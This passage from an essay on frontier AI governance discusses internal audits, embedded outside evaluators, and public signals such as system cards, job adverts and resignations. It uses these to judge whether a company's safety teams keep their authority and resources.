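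One of his conditions for good audits is support from senior management, including time, prompt answers and extra auditors after a restructuring. An internal audit department therefore shares some weaknesses with the safety team it would examine. A chief executive who has lost interest in both can withhold support from them, unless the board controls the audit budget and notices when the auditors stop making requests.

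Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) write in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* that auditors could test models for dangerous abilities, test the systems around the models, such as access controls and monitoring, or review governance, meaning who decides on releases, who can overrule whom and how concerns reach the top. A governance review would be the natural place to look for the effects of changing whom a safety team reports to. Gomez and colleagues rate it the cheapest of the three and the least disruptive to releases.

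They also consider its results the slowest to go out of date, because governance structures change infrequently. That may be true of a bank, but OpenAI has reorganised its safety work repeatedly since 2024. An auditor who visited only in January would have missed the whole period in 2026 when OpenAI had a new head of Preparedness. Gomez and colleagues also discuss quarterly, continuous and ad hoc audits. For reorganisations, it would probably work best to audit when the change is announced and again six months to a year later.

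Auditors' level of access matters as much as how often they visit. Organisation charts would show that a team had moved, and machine logs would show how much computing power it received. Interviews might show that its members had stopped raising concerns. Gomez and colleagues point out that wider access makes an audit better but puts more secrets at risk. The risk to secrets is smaller when tracking management support than when testing models, since an auditor can count a team's computing hours without seeing what the team ran.

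### Outside evaluators inside the company

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to bringing in evaluators from outside organisations. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, and its "embedded assessors" followed later that year. OpenAI does not write the assessors' performance reviews, which gives them a protection that its own safety staff lack.

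The EU code offers a standard for judging the access independent evaluators get. Once a model is on the market, they should be able to use its most capable version, read its written reasoning where that exists, and test a version with the fewest safeguards. The company may not retaliate against them for their findings. It should not delay publication for more than 30 business days except in unusual cases, such as when publication would increase the danger.

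All of this access is to the model, so an evaluator could discover that a model helps people make weapons and still not know that the company's own evaluation team had lost half its computing power. Someone who works in the building could learn more, such as how many days testers get before a launch, how long their requests wait, and whether the head of safety still attends the meeting where managers decide on release. To report a loss of support with any confidence, an assessor would also need staff numbers, computing records, and permission to discuss them.

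Another limit is that the assessors arrived after OpenAI's reorganisations of July 2026, so they have no earlier observations of their own. They could describe the safety teams' present position and detect later changes, but to judge the effect of the merger they would have to rely on old records and participants' memories.

Employees may also be careful about what they tell an assessor. After OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers that autumn, anyone who wanted to complain to an assessor would first want to know, in writing, which subjects they were allowed to discuss.

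A company that admits evaluators voluntarily can also end their access, subject to any contract it has signed, so an evaluator who expects to return for the next model has a reason to keep criticism mild. A bank cannot end its supervisors' access when it dislikes their questions. None of the twelve frameworks that SaferAI scored promised to let outside evaluators write their reports independently and without suppression. An evaluator that relies on the developer's fees has a further reason to keep criticism mild, and would not count as independent under the EU code, which rules out any financial dependence on the developer.

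Giving evaluators access for a fixed term would help, as would requiring the company to tell its board and a regulator if it ended that access early. Outsiders would then at least learn that access had stopped, even if the evaluators could not publish the reason.

### Signs that anyone can see

Everyone else has to work from what companies publish and what people say when they leave. Job adverts are a surprisingly good source on reporting structure because they sometimes name the manager the new employee will report to. A change from "head of safety" to "head of research" between two adverts for the same post would show a move the company had not announced. Adverts are much worse evidence about resources. Twelve vacancies on a safety team may mean the company is expanding it or that twelve people have left, and some posts stay vacant for a year.

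System cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, describe the tests a model went through. Readers can compare successive cards to see whether the company has dropped a test or whether outside testers had less time than before. A shorter list of tests may mean that the evaluators lacked computing power, or that models had outgrown the old tests. The cards rarely show how much authority evaluators have, since a developer has little reason to describe the occasions when it overruled them. A missing card can also show whether a developer keeps its promises. xAI released its model Grok 4 without one, although it had committed to sharing evaluation results.

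Resignations attract attention and are easy to misread. Suppose each of ten developers has a safety team of 40 people, and each person has a 15% chance of leaving in a given year for ordinary reasons. An average team loses six people. A particular team has only about a 7% chance of losing ten or more, but there is about a 50% chance that at least one of the ten teams will. Reporters will write about that team, and the departures will look like a response to something its managers did.

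Real departures are less independent than this because friends leave together and rivals hire whole groups, so innocent clusters are even more common. The reasons people give are therefore better evidence than the number who leave, particularly if several people who left at different times describe the same refused request or cancelled test. Silence is hard to interpret, since former employees may have signed agreements not to criticise the company. Among the twelve frameworks, only Anthropic's included a promise not to use such agreements to stop people from raising safety concerns in public.

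Press reports have so far been the quickest source. WIRED made OpenAI's July memo public within days of the merger, far sooner than an annual audit would have, and no law required OpenAI to publish it. But reporters depend on people willing to talk, often anonymously, and unhappy employees have more reason to talk than contented ones. Well-known companies also get most of the coverage, so a smaller developer could dissolve its only evaluation team unnoticed.

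In a dispute like the one over OpenAI's Preparedness team, reporters could ask how many evaluators the team had before and after the change, how many computing hours they get, and which manager sets their pay. A developer could release all three facts without revealing how its models work, and outsiders could use them to check whether the team now existed only in name.
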